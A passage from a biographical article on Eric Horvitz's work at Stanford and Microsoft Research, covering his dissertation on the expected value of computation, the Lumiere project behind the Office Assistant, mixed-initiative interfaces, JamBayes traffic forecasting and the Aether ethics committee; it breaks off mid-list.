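# Eric Horvitz at Microsoft Research before he became chief scientific officer

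## Stanford, the thesis on limited computing time, and the move to Microsoft

Eric Horvitz is an American computer scientist, also trained in medicine, who became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer in March 2020. He finished his doctoral dissertation at Stanford in December 1990 and joined Microsoft's young research division in 1992 or 1993 (accounts differ). There he and his colleagues David Heckerman and Jack Breese started a group for decision theory, the study of choosing actions based on how likely and how good their possible outcomes are. In 2008 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers. From 2017 until 2020 he ran Microsoft Research Labs, which included the company's research labs in North America, Britain and India but not Microsoft Research Asia.

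In his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), Horvitz looked for a principled way for a computer to decide how long to think before it acts or gives advice. Emergency physicians face the same problem, since thinking longer usually improves a decision but the patient may get worse in the meantime. Three Stanford professors signed the work: Ronald Howard, the principal adviser and a founder of decision analysis (applying decision theory to real choices); Edward Shortliffe, who had built the medical program Mycin in the 1970s; and George Dantzig, of the operations research department. In the acknowledgments, Horvitz thanks the philosopher Patrick Suppes as an early supporter.

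### One decision at a bedside

The running example in the dissertation is a 79-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure, which can stop her heart unless a ventilator breathes for her. Or she may be in distress but stable, in which case a ventilator would needlessly expose her to the risk of a blocked airway, a long hospital stay and pneumonia.

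Probability here means a degree of belief. A doctor who puts the chance of failure at 20% is describing her own knowledge, and the number should change as evidence comes in. Suppose a certain blood reading turns up in 90% of failing patients and 30% of stable ones. Of 100 patients like this one, 20 are failing and 18 of those show the reading, while 80 are stable and 24 of those show it. So 18 of the 42 patients with the reading are failing, and the doctor should raise her estimate to about 43%. This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, and people who treat probability this way call themselves Bayesians.

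The other ingredient is utility, a number that says how good an outcome is for the person concerned. Horvitz supposes that a clinician has supplied these:

| | Respiratory failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Do not ventilate | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The scale comes from Howard. It is based on an imagined treatment that would either erase the whole incident or kill the patient immediately and painlessly. The utility of her present situation is one minus the highest risk of death she would accept to take the treatment. A utility of 0.40 therefore means she would accept up to a 60% risk of death.

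Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. At 43%, ventilating scores 0.57 and holding off scores 0.59, so the doctor should hold off. The two lines cross at about 46%. Above that she should ventilate, and one more bad sign would probably be enough to change the decision.

Real patients present dozens of findings that bear on one another, and the dissertation uses Bayesian networks, under the older name belief networks, to handle them. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows for the probabilistic links between them. A program can use it to calculate how likely each cause is, given what someone has observed. The intensive-care network in the dissertation, ALARM, has 37 nodes. Each missing arrow represents an assumption that two variables have no direct bearing on each other, and these assumptions keep the calculation manageable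 up to a point. In 1987 Gregory Cooper, a colleague of Horvitz's, proved that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a method that stays fast on every network as networks grow.

Difficulties of this sort had already turned most AI researchers away from decision theory. Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that people with limited minds look for solutions that are good enough, and by the 1970s medical programs such as Mycin were scoring diagnoses with ad hoc numbers. Horvitz was not persuaded, because he and Heckerman had analyzed several of these scoring schemes and found that they assumed at least as much independence between symptoms as the simple probabilistic programs of the 1960s, though less visibly. He proposed keeping decision theory and using it a second time, to decide how much calculation a decision deserves. This is a form of metareasoning, or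 reasoning about how to reason.

### Answers that improve with time

Metareasoning of this kind is of little use if a program produces nothing until it finishes. Horvitz illustrates this with sorting. Heapsort finishes sooner than shellsort, but in his comparison it has no value if a deadline interrupts it, whereas shellsort will already have put the file in rough order. He calls methods like shellsort "flexible" and wants their results to improve steadily with extra time and eventually become exact.

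Most computer scientists now call these anytime algorithms, a name Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988 in work on planning. In his dissertation, Horvitz describes their ideas as similar to ones he had published in 1987, implying that he was first. He also credits the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 distinguished rationality that ignores the time and effort of thinking from rationality that accounts for them, and who later suggested controlling a chess program that way. Horvitz and Dean's group seem to deserve joint credit for the algorithms, and Good credit for the underlying idea.

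Horvitz, Cooper and Jaap Suermondt devised bounded conditioning, a flexible method for Bayesian networks. Loops, where two nodes connect by more than one path, make a network hard to solve. Fixing the values of a few well-chosen nodes removes the loops and leaves an easy problem. In the ALARM network, five such nodes are enough. Their values combine in 108 ways, so one hard problem becomes 108 easy ones, each weighted by the probability that its combination of values is the true one.

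The program solves the heaviest subproblems first. Each unsolved subproblem can add between zero and its full weight to the probability of respiratory failure, so the program always has a lower and an upper bound. The gap between them is the total weight still unsolved. Since a few subproblems often carry most of the weight, the gap tends to close quickly at first and slowly later.

### The expected value of computation

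When should the program stop? The quantity that settles it is the expected value of computation (EVC):

EVC = (expected utility of the decision after more computing − expected utility of the decision now) − cost of the extra delay

It is worth continuing to compute as long as this is positive. In the simplest case, the answer's quality after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where *k* is how fast the method improves, and each second of delay reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount *C*. The best time to stop is when the gain from computing further equals the loss from delay, at *t* = ln(k/C)/k. If *k* is 0.02 and *C* is 0.002, that is 115 seconds. Doubling *C* reduces it to 80.

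Real problems have no formula for how the answer will improve, so Protos, the program Horvitz built to test the idea, has to estimate the improvement. After each subproblem, Protos has an upper and a lower bound, and if it must act, it uses the midpoint. It can calculate how narrow the gap between the bounds will be after the next subproblem, because the weights are available in advance. But it cannot calculate where the narrower gap will fall within the present one, so it treats every position as equally likely, finds the best action for each, averages the utilities and subtracts the utility of acting now.

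Take the woman in intensive care again, with bounds of 30% and 70%, and suppose the next subproblem will shrink the gap to 20 points. The midpoint is now 50%, so the best action is to ventilate. The new midpoint could land anywhere from 40% to 60%. Over most of that range ventilating is still right and the extra work would have changed nothing. Only between 40% and 46% would it change the decision, and the average gain over the whole range comes to about 0.006. On Howard's scale that is some 6,000 micromorts, a micromort being a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the next few seconds of delay cost her more than that, Protos should recommend the ventilator immediately. (Horvitz found, when he interviewed an intensive-care physician, that asking about the cost of delay in micromorts per second worked well.)

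Protos looks several steps ahead before it stops computing, because solving one more subproblem may not help even when solving three more would settle the decision. Preparing the weights also takes time, so Protos first makes a rough check based on how quickly the bounds have closed in past cases, and it acts at once if the result looks unpromising. Part of this work appeared the year before the dissertation in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), which described Protos and offered it as a model of rationality when resources are scarce.

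### Heart failure or blood loss

Chapter 7 of the dissertation follows Protos through a series of cases. In one, a patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The two remaining explanations are left-ventricular failure, in which the heart's main pumping chamber is too weak, and hypovolemia, in which bleeding or dehydration has left too little fluid in the circulation. Doctors treat hypovolemia with fluids and ventricular failure with drugs that remove fluid, and choosing the wrong treatment can kill the patient.

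Horvitz gives correct treatment of hypovolemia a utility of 1.00 and correct treatment of ventricular failure 0.20. Treating for ventricular failure by mistake has a utility of 0.40, and treating for hypovolemia by mistake 0.05. With these utilities, the doctor should treat for ventricular failure only if its probability is above 80%. Delay reduces the value of both correct treatments, at a rate of 0.001 per second for ventricular failure and 0.0002 for hypovolemia. Horvitz then runs the case again with the rate for ventricular failure doubled.

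| | Instant, perfect answer | Protos | Solving all 108 subproblems first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular failure rate 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.21, after 89 seconds | 0.18 |
| Ventricular failure rate 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.20, after 113 seconds | 0.18 |

In the first run, Protos stopped after 11 subproblems and recommended treating for hypovolemia, whereas an infinitely fast computer would have recommended treating for ventricular failure. Protos still did better than a full solution, which takes over 14 minutes on this network.

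Surprisingly, Protos computed for longer in the second run, when delay did more harm. The simple formula above implies the opposite, and in an earlier example in the dissertation a faster loss of value does shorten the run. But doubling the rate also changes the threshold. As treating ventricular failure loses value, the probability needed to justify it rises, and it rises faster at the doubled rate. In the earlier example, Protos stopped at both rates when the threshold met a bound, so a faster rise ended the run sooner. Here, the first run ended before the threshold met either bound, because the EVC reached zero. In the second run, computing remained worthwhile until the rising threshold met the upper bound at 113 seconds.

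Horvitz writes that in this second run Protos now recommended treating for ventricular failure, but this looks like a slip in the text. Protos stopped because the upper bound on the probability of ventricular failure had dropped below the threshold (about 84% by then, going by the printed utilities), and under Horvitz's own rule, a probability below the threshold means treating for hypovolemia. The stopping times are unaffected.

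The gains vary widely. In another case on the same network, Protos stopped after nine seconds and one subproblem, with a utility of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the full solution. In a case of pneumonia or congestive heart failure, it gained nothing. A simpler program could skip the EVC and stop when a bound crosses the threshold. In the first run above, that rule would have come within 0.01 of Protos, though in a different pneumonia case it fell 0.04 short. Horvitz acknowledges the biggest limitation, which is that he made the patients deteriorate faster than most real ones do because his networks were too small to strain the method. The cases therefore show that the method works but give very little evidence of whether it would help on a ward.

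### Thinking about thinking about thinking

Calculating the EVC takes time as well. Should the program then calculate whether that calculation is worth making, and so on without end?

Horvitz's first answer is to subtract the time spent on metareasoning from the total, and he writes a version of the EVC that accounts for the time needed to compute it. His stronger answer is that the regress is a problem only if reasoning about a problem is as hard as solving it, which it need not be. In Protos, the lower level has 108 interconnected subproblems, while the upper level is one formula with a few inputs. He argues that a single layer of control that takes little computation probably captures most of the benefit, and that a designer can stop there.

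He admits that stopping there is itself a judgment no one has calculated. He also accepts that trying to prove a procedure absolutely optimal may lead to an infinite regress of analyses. In the models he built, small errors at the upper level hardly changed the decision to stop, and he believes this is normally the case. That is reasonable as engineering, but it rests on a few of his own models and would not satisfy a philosopher who wanted a definition of rational thought.

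Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by comparing whole programs rather than asking which calculation an agent should make next. For a given machine and environment, they call a program bounded optimal if it has the highest expected utility of all the programs that could run on that machine. That program might do some metareasoning or none, but the agent faces no regress either way, because all the optimizing happens before it runs. Finding the best program is infeasible in most cases. Russell and Subramanian prove results for restricted kinds of task, and they also define a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best one on hard enough problems when given a machine faster by some constant factor.

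Horvitz coined the term *bounded optimality*. On his web page of that name, he traces it to his 1987 conference paper and defines it as getting the highest expected utility from a reasoning system, given its hardware and the problems its environment will present. That definition already covers the design of a whole system over its lifetime. But in his dissertation he works out one decision at a time, and he concedes that decision scientists had few tools for valuing a long history of actions. Russell and Subramanian put the broader idea into a form that allowed theorems to be proved about it. Unlike Simon, who accepted solutions that were good enough, all three wanted the best that a limited machine can do.

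### Pathfinder and the offer from Microsoft

The dissertation's second strand concerns another scarce resource, the attention of the person using the program. It grew out of Pathfinder, a system that helped pathologists identify diseases from slides of lymph-node tissue. This is hard for a generalist, who must tell about 30 malignant diseases from about 30 benign ones, many of which look alike. The pathologist entered a few features seen under the microscope, and Pathfinder worked out a probability for each disease, then suggested which of some 120 features to look for next. It chose by value of information, an older measure related to the EVC. A feature's value of information is how much knowing it would improve the expected value of the decision, minus the cost of finding out.

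Pathfinder's suggestions could be correct and still baffle the user. The question that best separates 60 diseases at once may make no sense to someone who is wondering whether the tissue is cancerous. Horvitz found that pathologists work through groups of diseases, first deciding between benign and malignant and then narrowing down, and that different experts group the diseases differently. He built a feature that let Pathfinder choose its questions using whichever grouping the user preferred. This lost some precision, but he argued that slightly worse advice may be more useful if the doctor can understand it. Heckerman also worked on Pathfinder, mainly on how to get probabilities out of experts efficiently.

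Two companies put this research to commercial use. IntelliPath sold a version of Pathfinder to pathologists, and Knowledge Industries, which Horvitz, Heckerman and Breese founded, built diagnostic programs on Bayesian networks. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, sought the three out at this stage. In GeekWire's 2024 history of AI at Microsoft, Horvitz says he was won over when Myhrvold leaned in and told him that "Bill Gates is a Bayesian" who wanted the group's work in everything Microsoft made. Horvitz was recalling the conversation some thirty years later, so the wording may not be exact.

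Accounts differ on whether Microsoft bought the startup or only hired its three founders. According to GeekWire, Microsoft acquired the company in 1992 and brought the three men to Redmond. Heckerman remembers talks about buying the company that ended with Microsoft hiring the founders instead, and most accounts date Horvitz's arrival to 1993. Heckerman took part in the talks, and his version would also explain the dates if the talks took place in 1992 and the move followed some months later. GeekWire also reports that Horvitz had both his doctorate and his medical degree before the startup. The date on his dissertation supports this for the doctorate, but GeekWire gives no year for the medical degree.

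## The decision theory group and the Office Assistant

At Microsoft, Horvitz, Heckerman and Breese formed the Decision Theory and Adaptive Systems Group (DTAS), and by 1995 some of its work was in Microsoft Office. The Answer Wizard in Office 95 let people ask for help in their own words, at a time when most help systems looked for exact matches. Someone who asked how to print sideways could get the page on landscape printing. Horvitz says Microsoft Research developed the underlying method in collaboration with the Office group. In a later Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*, Steven Sinofsky, a manager on the Office team, gives more of the credit to one of his new hires. The new hire worked with the researchers and built a tool that the writers of help topics used to attach loosely related terms to each one.

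In a profile of Heckerman, Microsoft (1999) credits his group with the troubleshooters in Windows 98 and on the company's support website, which took users through a series of questions to find the cause of a fault such as a printing problem. The group also had a prototype junk-mail filter. Heckerman received his first junk message in December 1996, and he recalls that he and Horvitz thought of a filter at about the same time. The prototype ran on each user's computer and adapted to what that person counted as junk, since a small business might want to read offers of credit. By default, it only colored suspect messages, so an error did little harm.

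*Pregnancy and Child Care*, a Microsoft CD-ROM from 1996, was the product closest to the group's medical work. A parent chose a concern and answered questions, each depending on the previous answer, until the program reached a tentative diagnosis. GeekWire quotes a local newspaper of the time that noted the contribution of Horvitz's research.

### Hidden experts

Lumière, a more ambitious project, began in 1993. It aimed to infer what a program's user was trying to do and whether they wanted help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first checked whether human experts could do this.

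They gave volunteers tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice on a second screen. The advice actually came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteers' screens but did not know what the tasks were. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" study, because a hidden person does the work of the machine. Leah Kaufman, a colleague thanked in the paper, managed the sessions.

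The experts could identify people's goals, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice hindered the volunteers, who took the suggestions seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. After a wrong guess, they would often try out whatever feature the expert had mentioned. Seeing this, the expert would conclude that the guess had been right and send more advice along the same lines. With practice, the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps and began it with "if you are trying to". Horvitz and colleagues give no participant numbers or timings, so there is no way to tell how much harm the bad advice did.

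### From mouse clicks to probabilities

These sessions gave the researchers a list of clues. A person who opens menu after menu is probably looking for something. Undoing a command, or closing a dialog box straight after opening it, suggests an unwanted result. A sudden pause may mean that the person is puzzled or has been interrupted, for example by a phone call.

A Bayesian network can handle this ambiguity. In a small example from the paper, needing help makes both pauses and menu searches more likely, while a distraction makes only pauses more likely. A pause together with a menu search is therefore better evidence than a pause alone that the person needs help. The person's experience and the difficulty of the task also affect the estimate.

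Excel was not built to report such clues, so its developers helped the researchers make a special version that sent out a stream of raw events, such as menus opening or cells being selected. The researchers then wrote a small language for turning the stream into evidence. It had operators for how often an event occurred within a given time, for events in a particular order, and for a period with no activity. A designer could define "paused after scrolling" as a scroll followed by a set number of seconds of inactivity, then use that definition to build others. The system could also adjust these times to match how fast a person normally worked.

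Old evidence had to count for less than new evidence. For some clues, experts set how long an action kept its full weight and how quickly that weight then faded, sometimes as a half-life measured in user actions.

The finished prototype covered about 40 problems that Excel users might have. When someone typed a question, another component looked for some 600 terms and used them to estimate how likely each problem was. The program then combined the two sets of probabilities by weighted multiplication, so the same question could bring up different help depending on what the person had just been doing.

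The prototype also calculated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. In one demonstration, a small window of suggestions appeared after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The user set how high the probability had to be with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". Horvitz calls it a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, a web page about the work. The window did not interrupt typing, and if the user ignored it, it displayed a brief apology and vanished. The program would not offer help again until its list of likely topics changed.

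### What reached Office 97

The researchers demonstrated Lumiere to the Office division in January 1994. Gates introduced the resulting Office Assistant at the launch of Office 97 in November 1996 (*Office Assistant Demonstration*). It was an animated character, by default a paper clip named Clippit, which nearly everyone came to call Clippy. Horvitz and colleagues openly acknowledge that it differed considerably from their prototype.

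| | Lumiere prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| User's skill | Stored profile, updated over time | Not considered |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analyzed separately |
| Unrequested help | When the probability passed the user's threshold | Tips triggered by rules |

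The last difference mattered most. In the Assistant, the Bayesian part ran only when the user asked for help, and a fairly simple set of rules from the Office team made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan, because they thought the tips would distract people. His page mentions Office 2003, so at least part of it dates from after the Assistant had become a joke. But he had already told Salon (1997) that the Assistant was "very much a first pass" and quite limited by the standards of the research. This is good evidence that he saw the gap between the Assistant and the research early, but not that he had warned anyone about it.

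Microsoft's descriptions obscured the difference. According to the profile of Heckerman, the unrequested help came from DTAS technology, but the researchers say that this part did not use it. Even the 1998 paper's summary describes the Lumiere prototypes as the basis for the Office Assistant, while the more careful summary on Microsoft's website describes them as the basis for "components of" it.

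### The Office team's account

Sinofsky gives the Office team's account in *Hardcore Software*, an online memoir. Office had grown so complicated that people depended on whichever colleague had mastered it, and customers wrote in asking for features it already had. His team wanted the software itself to give the kind of help that colleague gave. They chose a character partly because of research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford, who had found that people treat computers much as they treat other people. Bill Gates was unconvinced and called the character the clown.

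Sinofsky agrees that the hardest part was deciding when to step in, but he also faults the Bayesian method. He writes that it "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. He considers a tip in Word the great mistake. When someone typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the character offered to help write a letter, and accepting opened a complicated form full of options that most people never used. A few years later, one of the researchers told *The Economist* that the problem was that Office had used too little of their technology. This hurt Sinofsky, who considered the Assistant as much their work as his team's.

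The two accounts may be compatible. Perhaps the Office team tried to infer when people wanted help, found that this did not work across so many commands, and fell back on rules, although neither Sinofsky nor Horvitz describes that sequence. The letter tip does look like a rule, since a fixed pattern of typing set it off. Neither man reports a trial of Lumiere's threshold with ordinary Office users, so the idea that using more of the research would have saved the Assistant is a guess. The argument over AI in Office was still going on in 2008.

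Memories of the testing differ too. Sinofsky recalls tests in several countries and more praise than people would now believe. Neowin's *Microsoft ignored focus group feedback about Clippy* reports on a documentary in which the former Microsoft executive Roz Ho recalls rather negative feedback from focus groups. She says most of the women found the characters too male and felt that they leered. Sinofsky and Ho may be remembering different tests.

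### Why people disliked Clippy

Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001, according to Fortune (2016). *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) dates its end to 2006. By then, outside researchers Serenko, Bontis and Detlor had surveyed 261 students who knew the Office characters, most of them in their early twenties, for *End-user adoption of animated interface agents in everyday work applications*. On a scale of 1 to 7, the students' average ratings were 3.34 for the characters' usefulness, 3.32 for enjoyment and 3.13 for intention to use them. These scores are low, but not as low as Clippy's reputation would suggest.

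Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for a 2003 thesis on why people hated the paper clip. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he concluded that both the idea and its execution were to blame. Like Sinofsky, he singled out the letter tip. He also found that the character made people feel less in control and broke ordinary rules of politeness, although some users found it helpful or entertaining.

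Some of the anger may have been misdirected. Nova (2009), in *About why people hate Clippy*, quotes Swartz's finding that even fairly experienced users thought the Assistant was responsible for features like automatic formatting. McGrenere and Moore (2000), in *Are We All In the Same "Bloat"?*, questioned 53 users of Word 97 and found that almost all of them disliked automatic features and some did not know how to turn them off. Swartz also found that beginners, whom the Assistant was supposed to help most, were confused about what it was for.

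### When to act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz examined when a program should step in. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program may take the next step toward the user's goal. Researchers at the time disagreed over whether to build programs that act for people or better tools for people to use themselves. Horvitz argued for combining the two.

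He lists 12 principles. For example, automation should do something clearly better than the user could do by hand, and the program should time its actions with the user's attention in mind. It should be easy to call up, dismiss and correct. When it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. Other principles concern polite behavior, remembering recent exchanges and continuing to learn from the user.

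His example is Lookout, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. Andy Jacobs was its main engineer. When the user opened a message, Lookout estimated the probability that they would want their calendar, using a text classifier by John Platt trained on about 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant messages. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If the message was vague, it might just show the right week.

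Whether to go ahead depends on four utilities. Let G mean that the user has the goal and A that the program acts, with ¬ for "not", and let p be the probability of G. The expected utilities are:

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Acting is better when p is high and worse when it is low. Horvitz finds the threshold, p*, by setting the two equal. Collecting the terms gives:

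p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and the one on the right is the harm of acting when they do not. Solving for p* gives:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. In Horvitz's dissertation, the same calculation gave a threshold of 46% for ventilating the patient, where the harm was 0.30 and the benefit 0.35.

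Suppose the utilities for a scheduling program are these (the numbers are invented):

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the program does not have the option of asking, it should act when the probability is above 0.4, because the harm is 0.4 and the benefit 0.6. If the user is busy and an unwanted calendar would be a serious nuisance, the 0.6 in the top row might fall to 0.1, which would raise the harm to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.6. If the user is in a hurry, the threshold could fall instead, because failing to help when help is wanted would be worse.

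The program could also ask the user. A question is less helpful than doing the right thing but less annoying than doing the wrong one. With the original numbers, the program should wait when the probability is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and act when it is above 0.6. Asking helps most at 0.4, where its expected utility is 0.86 and that of either alternative is 0.76. If questions were irritating enough to lower the utility of asking by more than 0.1, whether or not the user wanted help, the program should never ask.

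The rule also suggests what was wrong with the letter tip. Someone who types "Dear" is very probably writing a letter, but the rule depends on the probability that they want help with it. Most people can write a letter on their own, so the benefit of helping is small. With a harm of 0.4 and a benefit of 0.05, the threshold would be nearly 0.9.

Lookout came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. It also waited before offering help. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening their calendars and found that longer messages took more time, up to a point. The paper shows how to make such decisions, but it reports no comparison of people working with and without Lookout, so it doesn't show how much the decisions help.

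*Be Quiet?*, a paper by Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko at Georgia Tech that cites Horvitz's principles, reports an experiment in which 49 students edited a document in an unfamiliar program. Some had a printed manual, some had an animated assistant that answered questions, and the rest had an assistant that also volunteered suggestions. A hidden person controlled the assistant and volunteered a command only when the student was working inefficiently or the next step was obvious, and never more than once. Of the 15 students who received these suggestions, 12 liked them. Only four of the 18 whose assistant just answered questions liked the idea of adding suggestions, perhaps because of Clippy, which the students knew and mostly found annoying.

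This supports Horvitz's view that unrequested help can be welcome if it is relevant and well timed. But the students with suggestions were no faster than the others and remembered no more commands, even though a person chose when the suggestions appeared. Xiao and colleagues also mention an experiment by Wendy Mackay, in which people learned commands equally well whether or not the suggestions were relevant to what they were doing. Mackay's advice was to spend less effort on making assistants clever and to let people switch the suggestions on and off.

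## From researcher to director of Microsoft Research Labs

After the Office Assistant, Horvitz kept studying when a computer should interrupt someone and what is worth telling them. In a project called Bayesphone, a cell phone used expected utility to decide how to handle calls and when to ask its owner a question. In JamBayes, he and his colleagues forecast traffic in Seattle and warned commuters of trouble. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2012) describes the service. The newest work it cites is from 2005, so the project probably dates from several years before 2012.

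### Forecasting traffic jams

The researchers used many months of data from the Washington State transportation department's sensors along Seattle's highways to pick out 22 places where traffic often jammed. They then built a library of cases that linked the traffic at these bottlenecks to accident reports, weather, the time and day, school terms, holidays and big sports games.

Experts had supplied the probabilities for Pathfinder. For JamBayes, a program that Heckerman helped write learned the Bayesian network from the data. It tried many sets of links between the variables and scored each set on how well it fit the data. A single network covered all 22 bottlenecks, since a jam in one place affects others. For each jam, the network estimated the most likely time until the road cleared, and for each open stretch, the most likely time until a jam formed. A phone app displayed these times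 as small clocks on a map, with tick marks to show how uncertain they were.

The researchers used three-quarters of their 15 months of data to train the network and the rest to test it. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 minutes of the actual time. Forecasts of when a jam would clear were correct 65% to 87% of the time, depending on the bottleneck, with an average of about 77%. Forecasts of when a jam would form were correct 84% to 98% of the time, with an average of about 93%.

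The figures for jams forming are less impressive than they look. The app showed any time over an hour as "an hour or more", and the researchers counted that as correct whenever the real time was also over an hour. Open roads often stay open for hours, so a program that always predicted "an hour or more" might have scored well too. Horvitz and colleagues don't report how such a program would have scored.

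They also trained a second model for each bottleneck to predict when the main forecast would be off by more than 15 minutes. These models worked well enough to be useful at most bottlenecks, and the app put a question mark on forecasts that they flagged as unreliable.

Commuters already know that certain roads jam at rush hour, so telling them is of little value. The researchers built a rough model of what a typical driver expects, based on how often each bottleneck was jammed given the time of day, the day of the week, the weather, and whether it was a holiday. The app marked the actual state of a road as a surprise if it had a probability of 10% or less under this model. Horvitz had used a similar idea in the 1990s in Vista, a system for NASA's Mission Control that estimated what its users believed about the space shuttle's engines and chose what to display accordingly.

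JamBayes could also forecast surprises half an hour ahead. For example, an accident on the highway north of downtown could mean a 50% chance of unusually light traffic on a road across Lake Washington 30 minutes later. At many bottlenecks, the system could catch about half of the coming surprises with a false positive rate of about 5%. But because surprises are rare, many alerts would still be wrong. If a surprise followed one check in 20, there would be 50 surprises in 1,000 checks. The system would catch 25 of them and give about 48 false alarms, so about two in three alerts would be false.

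Unlike the Office Assistant, JamBayes let people choose which events they were alerted about. They entered their routes and commuting hours, and could turn off phone alerts while at their desks. More than 2,500 people at Microsoft used the service.

Horvitz continued to work on medicine. In a 2018 lecture covered by GeekWire, he described a Microsoft program that identified patients likely to return to the hospital within 30 days of going home. By one estimate, the program could reduce readmissions by 18% and a hospital's costs by nearly 4%.

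### The 2008 review and the turn to neural networks

AI still had skeptics inside Microsoft. Around 2008, shortly before Gates gave up his daily role, Horvitz attended an internal review of AI in Office with him, chief executive Steve Ballmer and co-founder Paul Allen. Horvitz told GeekWire that when Gates asked about AI, someone on the Office team answered that "AI doesn't really work." Horvitz, who was president of the AAAI that year, stood up and said they did not want to sound like the Kodak boardroom when someone there said digital cameras didn't really work. He was recalling the meeting some 16 years later, and GeekWire quotes no one else who was there.

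Within a few years, speech recognition had given the company a better reason to take AI seriously. When Peter Lee arrived in 2010 to lead the Redmond lab, its researchers Li Deng and Alex Acero were working with two outside academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, to apply neural networks to speech. These are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Lee thought the project was ridiculous, but error rates fell dramatically over the following months. By the end of 2011, much of Microsoft's AI research had moved to neural networks.

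Neural networks differ from the Bayesian networks on which Horvitz had built his career. A node in a Bayesian network usually stands for something a person can name, such as rain or an accident. Most units in a neural network have no such meaning, but the network can learn patterns in sounds or pictures that nobody knows how to describe. Horvitz was open to the new methods. The *Publications* page on his website lists a 2015 paper, written with two colleagues, on a "deep hybrid model" for forecasting the weather.

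### Head of the Redmond lab, then of the labs outside Asia

Horvitz became deputy managing director of Microsoft Research in 2010, according to GeekWire. By the end of 2012 he was running the Redmond lab with Yi-Min Wang. They signed the lab's year-in-review post on Microsoft Research's blog, dated December 31, as managing co-directors. DeepAI's *Eric Horvitz*, a third-party profile, lists him as deputy until 2013, but the signed post is better evidence. Microsoft (2016) lists him as managing director of the lab, and he still held that post in late April 2017, when the University of Waterloo listed him as a speaker.

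Days later, Jeannette Wing, the corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, announced that she was leaving to lead Columbia University's Data Science Institute. Horvitz took over as director of Microsoft Research Labs. *Eric Horvitz, Former CCC Council Member, is New Head of Research* (Wright, 2017) calls him the new head of Microsoft Research, but his job was narrower. GeekWire lists the labs he ran as Redmond, New York, Bangalore, Cambridge in Massachusetts, and Cambridge in England. Microsoft's biography of him adds Montreal, which may have come under him later. Lee oversaw the Asian labs, and Harry Shum, who led the company's Artificial Intelligence and Research Group, oversaw all of its research.

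Horvitz told Quartz that he would set up an AI initiative in Redmond, make Microsoft Research a place that studied AI's effects on society, and bring AI expertise from the labs into Microsoft's main products. The initiative followed. By April 2018 he was directing an effort called Microsoft Research AI, according to *Eric Horvitz*, Carnegie Mellon University's biography for his lecture there.

There is some evidence of the social research too. Between 2017 and 2019, Horvitz and colleagues published papers on who read fake news during the 2016 election, on Russian propaganda on social media, and on how to find the blind spots of AI systems. In 2019 he and 12 other researchers published guidelines for designing software that uses AI. But some of this work must have begun before his promotion, and his own papers are weak evidence of whether the labs as a whole changed direction.

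The move into products is the hardest of his plans to trace. GeekWire credits his research with a feature of Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, that found promises in people's email and reminded them to follow through, but that feature came before the promotion.

### Aether

Horvitz also chaired Aether, an internal committee whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". According to *Aether Committee*, a page on his website, he founded it in 2016 with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* names the same two founders but gives the year as 2017. Horvitz's page also describes 2017 as the committee's first year, so the founders may have agreed to form it in 2016 and started work the next year.

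eWeek credits Shum and Smith with establishing it, and Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) reports that those two led it at the executive level. Possibly they supplied the authority while Horvitz ran the committee.

By April 2019, more than 100 employees belonged to Aether. It had a main committee and working groups, each with expert co-chairs. It had seven groups by 2020, according to VentureBeat's report on a case study by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley.

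The Sensitive Uses group dealt with risky products and sales. In 2017 it proposed a special review for any use of AI with a significant probability of:

- causing someone serious physical or psychological injury;
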